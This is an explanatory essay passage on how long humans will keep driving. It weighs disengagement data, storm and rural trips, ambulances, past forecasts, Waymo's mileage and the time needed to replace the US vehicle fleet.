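A disengagement doesn't show that the car needed a human driver. Khan and colleagues found that people initiated 86 per cent of disengagements in 2022 and 2023, some as a precaution. A disengagement is recorded the same way whether the car would have stopped safely by itself or was about to crash.

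Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests of a Prototypical Open-Source Level 4 Autonomous*, tried to separate these cases by checking the car's data after each event. Their research vehicle drove 236 km around Munich in September 2025 and had 30 disengagements, or one every 8 km. They attributed six to over-cautious safety drivers. In five others, a remote operator freed the stuck car. The worst weather was light rain, so the study doesn't help much with the argument about storms.

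The DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies, and it doesn't require them from deployed services. In February 2026, it was planning to replace them with other measures, including miles driven, hard braking and the number of times a driverless vehicle gets stuck. If companies also report dates and places, outsiders could match the stuck vehicles with weather records, which would be a much better test of whether automated cars can handle a storm.

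### Trips that cannot wait

Most trips can wait out any storms that driverless cars still can't handle. People can shop the next day or work from home, and the authorities already close roads to all drivers in the worst blizzards. Storms would force people to keep driving for decades only if some trips had to be made during them and only a human driver could complete those trips.

Rural areas seem to offer the best examples of places where people will still have to drive. A person who lives 30 km from a town may have no bus, and may need to fetch medicine or feed animals in the snow. A car that stops safely there can still leave its passengers in danger. An electric car with 30 kWh left in its battery can keep them warm for about 10 hours if the heater uses 3 kW. Remote assistance needs a phone signal, which many country roads lack.

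But the main obstacle to rural robotaxis is cost. If a car drives 30 km to pick up a passenger, takes them 10 km and then drives 30 km back, it covers 70 km but is paid for only 10. In a city, it might drive 2 km empty each way, or 14 km in total, so the rural trip needs five times as much driving. A household that owned a driverless car would avoid these empty journeys, but no carmaker sells one yet, and Mercedes doesn't expect to before 2030. Many rural people will therefore probably keep driving, even in good weather.

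Ambulances cannot wait either. They sometimes have to cross a junction against a red light, drive on the wrong side of the road or follow a firefighter's hand signals, so they will probably need human drivers for a long time. Automation would still help by letting both crew members treat the patient. Even if ambulances need trained human drivers for another 50 years, that is no reason for most people to learn to drive, just as most people rely on pilots without learning to fly.

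A small group of professional drivers works less well in a storm, when everyone who has to travel needs them at once. Suppose 100,000 people in a city normally travel by driverless car, and 5 per cent of them have to make a trip on a storm day. If each driver can make 20 trips a day, the city needs 250 drivers, perhaps for only five days a year. Without regular practice in snow, they would be unprepared for the conditions in which they were needed, like a Level 3 driver whose car hands over only in fog. Bus drivers and snowplough crews could do some of this work. A city that lets everyone else give up driving would still have to pay for this reserve, and would need to set it up before people lost the skills.

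Driverless trucks could wait out storms and still drive more hours a year than trucks with a single human driver. American rules let a truck driver drive for at most 11 hours before a long break. If a driverless truck runs for 20 hours a day, it gains nine hours a day, or 2,700 hours over 300 working days. Waiting out 20 storms of 12 hours each would use up 240 of those hours. Most goods could arrive late, but companies might keep human drivers for those that could not, such as road salt, heating fuel and hospital supplies.

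The premise that people will have to drive for decades therefore holds for some trips, but for fewer than the argument implies. It is strongest for emergency work and isolated homes, and much weaker for commuting and ordinary freight.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2019, Krisher reported for the Associated Press in *Five reasons experts think autonomous cars are many years away* that heavy snow hides lane lines and that researchers "so far haven't figured out a way around this". People working on the technology told him it would be 10 years to several decades before driverless cars carried passengers in every city.

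Around 2021, in Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype*, Steven Shladover, an engineer who had worked on transport technology for more than 50 years, said he expected limited automated trucking and package delivery within the decade. He thought it would take decades to approach nationwide deployment.

| Forecast or claim | Source | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
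| About 2016: widespread driverless cars by 2020 | Most major carmakers and technology companies, according to Scientific American | Wrong |
| 2019: fully autonomous Teslas by mid-2020 | Tesla, according to Krisher | Wrong: the system sold to owners still needs supervision |
| 2019: no way around snow-covered lane lines | Krisher | Partly overtaken: Waymo has driven in snow, but was still testing in November |
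| 2019: 10 years to decades until every city has a service | Developers, according to Krisher | Still open |
| About 2021: only mild weather, easy light and mapped areas in the coming years | Scientific American | Too cautious about darkness, rain and fog, but right about mapped areas |
| About 2021: limited driverless trucking this decade | Scientific American | Right: it began in Texas in 2025 |

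The optimists were far off on dates, and the sceptics were closer but tended to treat an unsolved engineering problem as a lasting barrier. Krisher's own article mentions that cars could already handle light snow in areas with three-dimensional maps. Such maps don't depend on visible lane lines, so the claim about snow was too strong even in 2019. A fair claim would have been that nobody had yet built a dependable service with this method, which is still true for heavy snow.

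Opinions differ less now than they used to. Waymo is preparing for snow, while the transport engineer Shannon Roberts still sees changing weather as a major problem for driverless trucks. Housel thinks the question now is in which conditions machines already drive better than people. These views are compatible, because a service can work well in Phoenix for years before it is reliable in Buffalo in January.

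Driverless cars still operate on a small scale. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Americans, who drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, cover that distance in about 45 minutes. All the miles in Waymo's count were in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta, which get little snow.

Growth has been fast. Waymo drove about 50 million of those miles before 2025, so it drove some 220 million in the following 18 months, or nearly 150 million a year. If that figure doubled every year, Waymo would need more than 14 years to match all the driving Americans do now, and few industries keep doubling for that long.

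### Replacing 290 million vehicles

Even a perfect driverless car would not replace human driving quickly. The United States has roughly 290 million cars and trucks, and Americans buy about 16 million new ones a year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about 18 years.

That estimate assumes that every new vehicle can drive itself from the first day. If the share instead rises steadily from zero to 100 per cent over 15 years, replacement takes about 26 years. It also assumes that the oldest vehicles always go first. If owners scrapped vehicles regardless of age, the share of the original fleet left after t years would be:

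share left = (1 − 16/290)^t

After 18 years, that is still 36 per cent. The real figure would be lower because old vehicles are much more likely to leave the road than new ones, but some people will keep a conventional car for 30 years.

Software updates could shorten the wait only for cars that already have suitable sensors and computers. If Tesla made all 3.2 million vehicles in NHTSA's investigation driverless, they would make up about 1 per cent of the fleet.

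Counting vehicles exaggerates how long human driving would last, because new cars cover more miles than old ones, and robotaxis cover even more. The average American vehicle covers about 11,400 miles a year. If a robotaxi covers 60,000, half of them without a passenger, it does the work of 2.6 average vehicles. About 110 million robotaxis could then do all the driving, and factories could build that many in about seven years at the current rate of sales. The fleet would have to be larger in practice, because most people want to travel at the same times of day.

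Cars are replaced slowly, and this is a better reason than snow to expect a lot of human driving in the 2040s. It would apply even if every road were smooth and dry. Someone who buys a conventional car in 2027 may still be driving it in 2045, but whether they have to drive will depend on whether a driverless car would come to their door, at a price they can afford, on the day they need it.
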